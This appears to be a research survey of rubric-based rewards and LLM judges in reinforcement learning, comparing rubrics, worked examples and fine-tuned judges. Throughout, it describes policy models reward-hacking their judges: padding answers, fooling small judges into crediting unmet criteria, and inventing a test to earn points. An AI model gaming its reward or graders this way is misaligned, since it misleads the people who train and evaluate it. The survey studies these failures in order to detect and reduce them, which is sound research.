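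Later revisions of the rubrics also improved the policies little, although *CARE* (2026) describes updating rubrics during training as the natural remedy for reward hacking. In the Qwen run, the first rubrics raised the expert reward, but three further rounds of feedback and rewriting hardly improved it. Even with a new rubric, the judge soon gave stories close to the maximum score, which left GRPO few score differences to learn from. A more selective revision might work better. Ye and Benton have the expert model write a new grading prompt from scratch, whereas *RARE* (2026) replaces only the criteria that no longer distinguish between answers.

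Per-prompt rubrics, which Ye and Benton wrote from two, four or six expert assessments each, were even less useful. Gunjal and colleagues' per-prompt rubrics did beat a generic list, but they came from reference answers, whereas a critique of one story may include little that helps to grade another story written for the same prompt. Ye and Benton also didn't search for the best of several per-prompt rubrics or check for over-optimization, so the comparison with shared rubrics is not quite fair.

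### The critiques as worked examples

A developer can also show the judge a few graded answers in full instead of condensing the critiques into a rubric. Ye and Benton gave the judge five stories or plans with the expert's complete assessments. With some of these prompts, the judge agreed closely with the expert before training, but the policy over-optimized against them faster than against rubrics, and new examples did not fix the judge afterwards. Advantage correlation therefore seems to be a fair guide for choosing between two rubrics but a poor one for choosing between a rubric and a set of examples.

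Examples worked better when they matched the prompt. When the Qwen judge saw two graded stories on the same topic as the story it was grading, training recovered about 35% of the gap using around 5,000 expert assessments. The expert reward then stopped rising, and at step 700 it fell sharply as the stories became extremely long and switched between languages.

Two studies outside reinforcement learning have also compared distilled guidance with stored examples. In one, *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer questions from seven classification datasets and then, after seeing the correct labels, explain why its answers were right or wrong. They then gave the model either one summary of all these critiques or the five most similar past cases with their critiques. The cases did better in 12 of 14 comparisons with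 two OpenAI models. With o4-mini, the summary did worse than no feedback on all seven datasets. But the result depends on the models, because the summary beat the cases on every dataset when o4-mini wrote the critiques for Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

Databricks' *MemAlign*, a tool that adapts a judge to experts' written feedback, keeps both general guidelines and individual examples. Removing either one lowered the judge's agreement with the reference scores. Databricks was testing its own product, and on a single criterion, but a judge plausibly needs both the general rules and examples of their exceptions.

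### The critiques as training data for the judge

Fine-tuning worked best by a wide margin. Ye and Benton trained the judge to reproduce the expert's whole assessment, including the critique, the score and the reasoning about the score. At fixed intervals, the expert assessed new answers from the current policy, and the judge trained on those assessments too.

With 20,000 expert assessments at the start and 10,000 more in each round, the Qwen policy recovered the full gap using a third as many assessments as direct training. With 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more in each round, it recovered about 80% of the gap using up to 20 times fewer. Haiku recovered the full gap even with the smaller numbers, using about 10 times fewer assessments than direct training.

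Fine-tuning the Qwen judge on a small batch made it agree with the expert less than before. Agreement recovered only with more data and several passes through it, so a developer with fifty critiques would probably do better to prompt the judge than to fine-tune it.

In one version, the judge graded stories while seeing the expert's critique and wrote an assessment in its own words. The researchers discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique, then trained the judge to write the remaining ones without seeing the critique. Critiques alone worked as well as critiques with scores, and both recovered about 80% of the gap. This is encouraging for fields where experts will readily explain what is wrong but would struggle to give consistent scores out of 100.

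The judge trained only on the expert's scores was much less robust, even when it had as much data as the largest run that used full assessments. Each update brought the judge back into agreement with the expert on the current stories, but the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps every time.

However, the judge that learned from critiques also writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, while the judge that learned from scores outputs a number directly. Some of the score-trained judge's weakness may therefore come from grading without reasoning rather than from the missing critiques. Training a judge to reason in writing but learn only from scores would separate the two effects, but Ye and Benton did not do this.

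Databricks found that written feedback had only a slight advantage over labels, and that the advantage shrank after about five examples. This is compatible with Ye and Benton's result, because Databricks measured agreement on a fixed set of examples. Ye and Benton's score-only judge also agreed well with the expert after each update, and failed only after a policy began to optimize against it.

### Why the rubrics stopped at a third of the gap

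Compressing the critiques may have removed something the judge needed. The per-prompt results for Qwen support this, since critiques that barely helped as rubrics recovered a third of the gap as worked examples. However, the examples also gave the judge the stories themselves. Writing the rubric is also unreliable. Ye and Benton found that collecting feedback on stories where the judge's scores varied most, or where the judge and expert disagreed most, did not improve agreement with the expert over choosing stories at random. Agreement differed more between two rubrics written from the same critiques than between the averages for these ways of choosing stories.

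But lost content cannot explain everything, because shared worked examples keep every word of the critiques and did worse than shared rubrics. The gap between rubrics and fine-tuning is also weaker evidence about compression than it looks, because each rubric condenses ten critiques while the fine-tuned judge learns from thousands. Most of the 3,000 assessments in the rubric run were used to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimization, which need only scores. It would be fairer to write the rubric from the same thousands of critiques, much as Zhou and colleagues distilled 7,700 comments, and then train on it.

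The judge may also have been too weak to apply the rubric. An 8-billion-parameter model can learn the expert's judgement, because the fine-tuned version did, but following a long list of scoring instructions is a different skill. Ye and Benton don't report having Opus itself grade stories with the rubric, which would test this. If its scores still matched its unaided ones, the problem would be the judge, and if they didn't, it would be the rubric.

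Haiku is a stronger judge, and the rubrics still didn't help it. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models benefit less from explicit guidance. Haiku may also have already shared much of the expert's taste, since both come from the same developer.

A third explanation is that the policy had already learned to exploit the judge by the time the new rubrics were introduced. Ye and Benton found over-optimization hard to reverse. After 350 steps, even newly written rubrics generally agreed with the expert less than rubrics had at the start, and Ye and Benton think prompt changes correct the judge less effectively as training continues. This could explain why the revisions failed, but not why the first rubrics, which graded a fresh policy, took it only about a third of the way.

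Restarting the policy would help settle the question. Ye and Benton did this with the fine-tuned Qwen judges. A new policy recovered the full gap when trained with the judges from the second and third rounds, but not with the judge from the first, which had seen only stories from the untrained policy. The feedback on later stories evidently taught those judges something useful. No one has restarted a policy with the later rubrics, so those rubrics may be better than they looked.

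Each method was run only once or twice, so small differences between methods mean little, but the gap between 35% and 80% is too large to be explained by the variation the researchers saw between runs.

### What a human expert might change

Performance gap recovered relies on a Claude model's judgments of quality, which may differ a lot from human judgments of short stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) collected ratings of 100 stories written by people and 100 written by five language models. Human readers found the two sets about equally creative (3.16 and 3.27 out of 5). A language model judge gave every AI-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity. On the stories written by people, the rank correlation between its ratings and the human ones was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

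Tutone and colleagues tested only one open-source judge, and Opus gives different AI-written stories clearly different scores on a 100-point scale. Still, nobody has checked whether human readers would notice or like the 39-point improvement.

Models are more plausible substitutes for experts when judging research plans. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two human experts' scores for 50 research proposals correlated at 0.56, and the three best model judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. A third expert who correlated at 0.56 with each of the first two would correlate at about 0.63 with their average, so the models came close to expert agreement. The results in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) are less favourable. Models' overall scores for grant proposals had an average correlation of 0.34 with one another but only 0.22 with reviewers' scores,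 which suggests that models share some preferences that reviewers don't.

Human experts would also be slower than Opus. If a critique takes ten minutes, the 3,000 assessments that start the smallest fine-tuning run would take 500 hours, and each later round would take another 250. The rubric method needs far fewer written critiques, but someone would still have to read and score thousands of stories. Opus's repeated scores for the same story vary by only 4 to 5 points out of 100, and a panel of editors would probably disagree by more.

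The length of the critiques could matter even more. Opus comments on a whole story in detail, and a judge trained on comments as short as those in HelpSteer3 would have much less to learn from each one. A rubric can combine short comments from many people, as the clinicians' checklist did, so the large advantage of fine-tuning over rubrics might shrink with human feedback.

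## When the rubric leaves something out

Critics comment on what is wrong with the answer in front of them and rarely mention what they take for granted. The expert who read the reading-app plan complained that it named no reading test. She didn't say that the test had to be real, because she had not yet seen a plan with an invented one. She also didn't say that a plan should be short enough to use, because this one already was.

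Suppose after some training the policy writes a plan that explains how pupils get into groups, names a made-up test, justifies the number of pupils and avoids the causal claim. It then adds two pages on the history of tutoring apps. This plan earns all 10 points, a reward of 1.0, and a short plan with a real test earns no more. A plan that leaves the choice of test to the school's reading specialist earns only 0.7. GRPO would therefore favour inventing a test over admitting that the choice is still open.

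No published study seems to have measured how much critics leave unsaid. But a complaint that something is missing usually becomes a criterion that rewards its presence, and three of the expert's four complaints were of this kind. Rubrics written in other ways also tend to reward what an answer includes. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* that rubrics mostly describe what an ideal answer contains and put less emphasis on faults. In their example, a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that also discusses how the resulting solid dissolves in acid, which the question didn't ask about, gets the same 9 points.

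### Separating judge errors from gaps in the rubric

A policy can earn more reward without writing better answers if the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet, or if the answer meets every criterion and is still poor. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and much more expensive to run. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers for evaluation but not for training.

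| Comparison | What stays the same | What a disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge and panel, both with the rubric | Answers and rubric | The training judge made an error |
| Panel with the rubric and panel without it | Answers and judges | The rubric misses something |

To follow judge errors during training, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge credited at each checkpoint but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They then calculated an exploitation rate:

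exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the judge newly credits a reading-app plan with meeting the assignment criterion (weight 5) and the test criterion (weight 3), and the whole panel rejects the credit for the test criterion, the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
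|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's medical answers | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel on its science answers | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | Rises from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rises from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the rate is more informative than its level, because a judge that makes random mistakes will newly credit some criteria wrongly at every checkpoint even if the policy has not changed. A rate of 15–21% therefore does not necessarily mean that the policy has learned to fool GPT-OSS-120B, though it evidently did learn to fool GPT-4o-mini. The rate also rose by about 25 percentage points when the researchers repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to small models.

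The pattern was the same on HealthBench. The untrained model scored 0.214. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score rose to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper says a quarter). With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 0.316 and stayed near its peak.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe how each of 53,447 wrong credits happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the judge had given credit when the answer met only some of a criterion's requirements. In 35%, it had credited something the answer only implied or left without the required support. In the remaining 29%, it had accepted something related in place of what the criterion required. With a reading-app plan, such a judge might credit a number of pupils that the plan never justifies, assume a method of assignment because the plan mentions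 two groups, or accept the app's own quiz as a reading test. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

The problem persists with newer small judges. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, and the training reward rose while the scores from three stronger judges fell. The judge often gave credit when the required content was completely absent. To correct for this, the paper subtracts that credit from the reward.

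### A warning signal without a judge

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each prompt, and compare how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

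The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like the ones it would write if it could read the criteria. Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

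This comparison is useful for detecting judge errors, but it can't detect a gap in the rubric. It uses answers written to satisfy the rubric, so a policy that has perfectly learned an incomplete rubric gets a perfect score.

When the untrained model could read the medical rubrics, the panel scored its answers 0.75. In the run with GPT-4o-mini, the policy never scored above 0.38 without seeing them. The model could therefore meet most of the criteria before training, and much of what it had to learn was probably which points the rubrics tend to include.

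### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the training reward and the panel's score stayed close together. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare answers to 500 medical prompts from the original model and the model trained with this judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. (The paper's table of agreement, which leaves out ties, implies 86% and 82%.) On 70% of the prompts without ties, the panel favoured the trained model with the rubric and the original model without it.

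The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and the rubrics mostly reward completeness. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% was on criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers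 improved the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A stock sentence telling the reader to see a doctor is an easy way to earn those points.

The answers also became almost three times as long, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As the answers to a prompt met more presence criteria, they made more factual claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed (−0.01). This suggests that the policy made more errors because it made more claims, not because each claim was less reliable. The rubrics gave it credit for the correct claims and mostly did not penalize the incorrect ones. The evidence is only correlational, and the researchers did not test whether adding criteria against errors would fix this problem.

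*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is about compensation between criteria, which is a different problem because the rubric does judge the qualities involved. A quality with no criterion is never scored, so changing the weights or the rule for combining scores can't make it count.

With a stronger judge, overall quality fell by 0.95 instead of 2.26 in medicine, according to GPT-5.4, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. In the science run with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained model won 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

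The reversal was also much milder on HealthBench prompts, where judges without the rubric preferred the original model on about 57% of the prompts that did not end in a tie. The paper links the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which 22.5% of the weight goes to checks for errors or unwanted content. Those rubrics can't explain these preferences, because the policy did not train on them and the judges did not read them. A more likely reason is that answer length grew less on these prompts, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

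### Are judges without the rubric a fair standard?

The judges without the prompt's rubric still had instructions, which named five qualities to rate. Padding lowers the score on two of them, conciseness and relevance. The instructions also told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. The two models' answers differ in much the same way. The judges were therefore applying a short shared rubric with different priorities, and some of their preference for the original model comes from the researchers' instructions.

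The instructions are reasonable, though, and most patients would probably agree with them. Three judge models from different companies all preferred the original model on 68% to 73% of prompts. The same judges also graded with the rubric, so a difference in their ability can't explain the reversal.

A bigger weakness is that no clinician compared the answers. The researchers checked the panel against medical and science experts, and it agreed with them about as well as human graders agree with one another in similar studies. But that check covered only whether answers met individual criteria. A model that can tell whether an answer mentions a side effect may still disagree with a doctor about which answer is better overall.

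In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, model judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, which gives some independent support to the direction of Mahmoud and colleagues' result. I trust the 78.4% figure less because they trained each configuration only once. Asking clinicians to compare a hundred of the 500 pairs would be a cheap way to settle how large the effect is.

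### Scoring answers on a random subset of criteria

If the same criteria earn points at every step, any shortcut that satisfies one of them pays off every time. Rubric Dropout, a method that Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, propose, makes such shortcuts pay less reliably:

1. At each training step, the method randomly drops a fixed fraction of each prompt's criteria, but always keeps at least three.
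2. The judge's verdicts on the remaining criteria determine the reward for every answer in the group.
3. At the next step, the method draws a new subset. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

All the answers in a group must be graded on the same subset of criteria, because GRPO compares them with one another. If one reading-app plan were graded without the assignment criterion and another without the test criterion, their scores would not be comparable.

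Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. To measure quality independently of the training reward, every 20 training steps they had GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policies' answers to prompts from other datasets. Medical policies answered 1,000 prompts from the hard subset of HealthBench, and science policies answered 368 from ResearchQA. The rubrics for these prompts share no criteria with the training rubrics.

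Without dropout, the two judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy first rose together. Around step 240, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The table gives Claude's scores, with the three columns on the right averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and test | No dropout, best checkpoint | No dropout, late | 30% dropped, late | 50% dropped, late |
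|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, HealthBench | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout usually helped late in training but hardly changed the best score a run reached. It also reduced the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but Claude rejected, from 40.4% to 37.2% for the 8B medical policy and from 37.3% to 29.5% for the science one. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical policy slightly worse than dropping none.

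The medical gains may be noise. The researchers trained the 4B medical policy twice with 50% dropout, and the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the single run without dropout. The main results report the 26.2. The 3.1-point difference between the two dropout runs is larger than any medical policy's gain in the table. The 8B science policy's gains of 6 to 7 points are more convincing.

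Dropout also did not stop the decline. With half the criteria dropped, the 8B science policy still lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In every row of the table, the best checkpoint without dropout scored higher than the later average with dropout. Picking the highest of about thirty noisy scores slightly overstates how good that checkpoint is, but a developer who can run a stronger judge every 20 steps would probably gain more by keeping the best checkpoint than by using dropout.

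A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. If two criteria require the same thing and each is dropped independently with 50% probability, the requirement disappears from the reward only 25% of the time. Dropping them as a pair raises that to 50%. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons. However, the 2.8-point gain, for the 4B medical policy, was measured against the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs. In the other pair of runs, ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

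### Whether dropout helps with a criterion nobody wrote

Dropout can't supply a missing criterion. It can only remove existing ones, and on average it pushes the policy in the same direction as the full rubric. Yang and colleagues show this for the advantage before GRPO rescales it within a group:

average advantage over random subsets = (1 − f) × advantage with the full rubric

Here f is the fraction of criteria dropped. A criterion that nobody wrote contributes nothing to the right-hand side, and so nothing to the left. Dropout does add noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. The researchers suggest that this noise slows the policy in learning narrow shortcuts more than in learning broad improvements, but they offer the idea as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

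In the reading-app rubric, dropping 30% of the four criteria means dropping one. The invented test earns its points whenever the test criterion remains, and is never penalized. Dropout can also remove protection that the rubric does have. In the earlier GRPO example, plan B met every positive criterion but made the unsupported causal claim, and its advantage was +0.06. When dropout removes the pitfall criterion, the four plans score 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and plan B's advantage rises to +0.79, so GRPO reinforces the unsupported claim as strongly as it reinforces the good plan.

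Dropout may help indirectly with the padding. Late in training without dropout, the science policy's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit. With dropout, the policy's output stayed more varied. The test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics, so the higher scores show some benefit beyond the training criteria. But Claude scored the answers against rubrics, and Yang and colleagues did not ask judges or people to compare the answers without a rubric, so nobody knows whether dropout would have prevented the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

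### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues start with a human-written rubric and add criteria as the policy's answers change. Their method, OnlineRubrics, has these steps for each prompt:

1. The current policy writes eight answers, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in eight pairs. For each pair, it looks for differences that the existing rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Its instructions limit it to differences it can find in the answers, and ask it to separate helpful answers from those that game the rubric.
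3. The model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, grades the answers with the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

For the reading-app prompt, the original model might write a short plan and the trained policy a padded one. After comparing them, o3-mini could add a criterion against material that does not help run the study. One criterion the method actually produced requires that the answer "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration".

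The researchers also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and the rubric contains only some of them. The difference between the policy update that the true reward would give and the one the rubric gives is then at most

(typical size of the policy's gradient) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit, but the result assumes that each new criterion belongs in the true reward. A mistaken criterion would add its own error.

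They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 general prompts for the first three tests below and on 1,864 expert science and mathematics prompts for GPQA-Diamond. A second version of AlpacaEval corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Reward in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
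| Judge's score, no rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Model-written rubrics | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| The same, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| The same, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

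OnlineRubrics beat the human-written rubrics alone on every test, by up to 8.6 points on AlpacaEval. Corrected for length, the gain is 2.4 to 3.5 points. On GPQA-Diamond, the gain is three or four questions out of 198.

The corrected scores also fit Mahmoud and colleagues' account. Training on human-written rubrics raised the ordinary AlpacaEval score by 16 points but did not raise the corrected score, so most of the apparent improvement seems to have come from longer answers. The correction also removes the advantage of human-written rubrics over model-written ones on AlpacaEval, although the human-written ones stayed slightly ahead on Arena-Hard.

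The fixed general requirements do surprisingly well. They come from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, which added to every checklist an item asking for a direct answer without irrelevant material. With the correction for length, they scored 30.3, compared with 30.4 and 31.5 for the two versions of OnlineRubrics. A developer worried mainly about padding could therefore get much of the benefit from one sentence, without having a model write new criteria at every step. On Arena-Hard, however, OnlineRubrics kept a lead of 2 to 3 points.

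Comparing the trained policy with the control can also fail to reveal a missing criterion when both have the same fault, such as inventing reading tests. This should matter most when the control is the previous policy, which is only one update older and so likely to share any fault that developed gradually. Using the previous policy as the control nevertheless gave slightly better results on most tests, which suggests that part of the gain comes from having more criteria suited to the sampled answers, and not only from catching new faults.

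No expert contributes after the original rubric is written. The new criteria depend on what o3-mini identifies, and it may not have information about whether a reading test exists. Fresh critiques from an expert could in principle provide that information, but Ye and Benton's later rubric revisions, which used fresh feedback from their stand-in expert, hardly improved the policy.

### Replacing criteria as the policy improves

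Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, also remove criteria during training. Their policy answers questions about sound recordings. For each question, Gemini 3.1 Pro listens to the recording and writes an initial rubric for the policy's reasoning. At every training step, Gemini reads the policy's eight answers, proposes new criteria, some of which describe faults, and drops any criterion that all eight answers pass or all eight fail. The reward also depends on whether the final answer is correct and includes a penalty for long reasoning, which the researchers justify by citing Mahmoud and colleagues.

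The resulting model was more accurate than others of similar size on three benchmarks. Its training questions came with correct answers, an advantage that a reading-app plan or a clinical note doesn't have.

Dropping a criterion that every answer meets saves judging, but it also removes the policy's reward for continuing to meet that criterion. *RuACT* (2026) instead splits such criteria into finer ones that share the original weight. It found that 61% of the criteria it observed across prompts were met by all the sampled answers or by none, so they had no effect on the update. Splitting them gives GRPO more differences between answers to learn from, but the finer criteria still cover only what was in the original rubric.

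Two other proposals address missing criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing defects in a rubric before training starts. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) distinguishes the number of listed requirements an answer covers from the quality of everything in the answer. If the reward measures that quality, the two pages on the history of tutoring apps could lower a plan's score even though no criterion mentions them. The invented test would lower it only if the judge could tell that the test does not exist.

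## When a criterion is vague

A rubric can cover every point the expert raised and still train the policy badly if one criterion is too vague. For example, whoever rewrote the critique of the reading-app plan could have turned the complaint about groups into "The plan is rigorous" instead of "States how the study assigns pupils to groups", while keeping the weight of 5.

### Three faults in one criterion

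Judges may disagree about what the new criterion means. One might look for a comparison group and another for a detailed timetable, and a single judge may answer differently when it grades the same plan twice. If two equally good plans both name a test and justify the number of pupils, but the judge calls only one rigorous, they earn 1.0 and 0.5, and in a group of two GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. Averaging repeated verdicts, as RLCF does, removes much of this noise, but it doesn't help if the judge consistently reads "rigorous" as "detailed" and the expert meant something else.

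Nearly every answer may pass a vague criterion. Plans from a competent model tend to look methodical, so the judge may well call them all rigorous. Every plan then earns the same five points, and the criterion has no effect on the update. A plan that explains how pupils get into groups gains nothing over one that doesn't, even with a weight of 50 instead of 5.

The word "rigorous" also gives the judge nothing specific to look for in the plan. The judge has to go by signs of rigour, such as technical vocabulary, numbered phases or a sentence describing the plan's methods as rigorous. Even if several judges agreed on every verdict and half the plans passed, the criterion would still reward these signs. A policy in training can add them far more easily than it can design a better study.

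A developer can test for these faults by having different judges grade the same answers several times, counting how many sampled answers pass, and deleting the required content to see whether the verdict changes. Zhou and colleagues' enforceability test would probably miss the problem here, because a model told to make a plan less rigorous would strip out most of its detail, and any judge would notice that.

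### Generic criteria and specific ones

Peer review is full of vague demands, and Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, used it to compare generic criteria with specific ones. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base to write reviewers' comments on AI papers, using real reviews of 15,819 conference papers and the authors' written replies. They split the reviews into about 40,000 weaknesses and matched each one with the passage of the reply that answers it. GPT-5.4 then rewrote each pair as a claim about what is wrong and suggestions on what to revise, where and how. The model first learned to imitate 90% of these comments, then trained with GRPO on the rest.

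For each weakness in the GRPO data, GPT-5.4 read reference comments and several comments, flaws included, from the partly trained model, then wrote a rubric for that weakness alone. A comment that breaks a hard constraint, for example by inventing something the paper doesn't contain, gets no credit. The judge scores the other criteria from 1 to 5 and weights them. The rebuttals influence the rubrics through the references.

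One example concerns a paper on the geometry of point clouds (sets of points that describe a shape). Its evaluation uses a toy dataset and is only qualitative.

| Part of the comment | Generic rubric | Rubric for this weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Explains why the experimental support is limited | States that the toy dataset has no numerical metrics |
| Remedy | Recommends stronger empirical validation | Proposes a synthetic experiment that varies curvature or sharp edges |
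| Measurement | Mentions possible quantitative analysis or comparisons | Names at least one kind of metric, such as reconstruction error |
| Place | No requirement | Says where the revision belongs, such as after the toy-dataset discussion |
| Purpose | Says the experiments would strengthen the paper | Explains what they would show about the method |

A comment asking for "additional experiments" with more datasets and comparisons could earn most of the points on a generic rubric, and it would fit almost any paper. Ma and colleagues point out that such a rubric cannot distinguish a missing robustness test from a missing baseline comparison or another missing experiment.

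They then trained the same model with different rewards. GPT-5.4 scored the results:

| Reward | Claims: technical accuracy | Claims: overall | Suggestions: actionability | Suggestions: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No GRPO, imitation only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| One fixed rubric per task | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Judge's direct score | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Rubric for each weakness | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

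The model trained with the fixed rubric did worse than the model without reinforcement learning on three of the four measures. Rubrics for each weakness beat the judge's direct score by 2.7 to 5.2 points.

Both generic rewards score qualities that don't change from paper to paper, so it is not clear why the direct judge did 4 to 8 points better than the fixed rubric. Some of the gap may be chance, because each reward has only one score on each measure. GPT-5.4 also wrote the rubrics, graded during training and gave the final scores. Human raters compared only the finished model with other systems, and slightly preferred it to GPT-5.1 overall. The researchers did not try rubrics written for each weakness without the flawed comments or the rebuttals, so the experiment doesn't show which of these made the criteria useful.

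### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A vague criterion may work well at the start of training, when some plans are obviously careless, and stop working once all of them are decent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a mathematical reason why a reward that fails among the best answers does the most harm. If training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal result is

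new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty, so a lower β means stronger training. Because the reward is in the exponent, the policy shifts most towards the answers with the highest rewards, and mistakes there count most.

As a constructed example of their formula, suppose the true quality of the untrained model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward equals true quality, except that it ranks one fifth of the answers in reverse order.

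| β | Average reward | True quality, best fifth reversed | True quality, worst fifth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Reversing the worst fifth has almost no effect, but when the reward reverses the best fifth, the policy eventually over-optimizes, dropping from 0.84 to 0.81.

Vague criteria usually produce ties, though, and a tie is less harmful than a reversed ranking. If the best fifth of answers all earned the same top reward, the policy would level off at a true quality of about 0.9. Quality would fall only if something else ranked the tied answers in the wrong order, such as a judge that credits longer answers too readily.

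Zhang and colleagues sharpen rubrics by comparing strong answers. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt and scores a pool of answers with it. It then compares the two highest-scoring answers and adds or rewrites criteria to capture what distinguishes them. Each further round starts from the revised rubric. In a medical example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms were tied. Comparing them produced a criterion requiring the answer to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them met.

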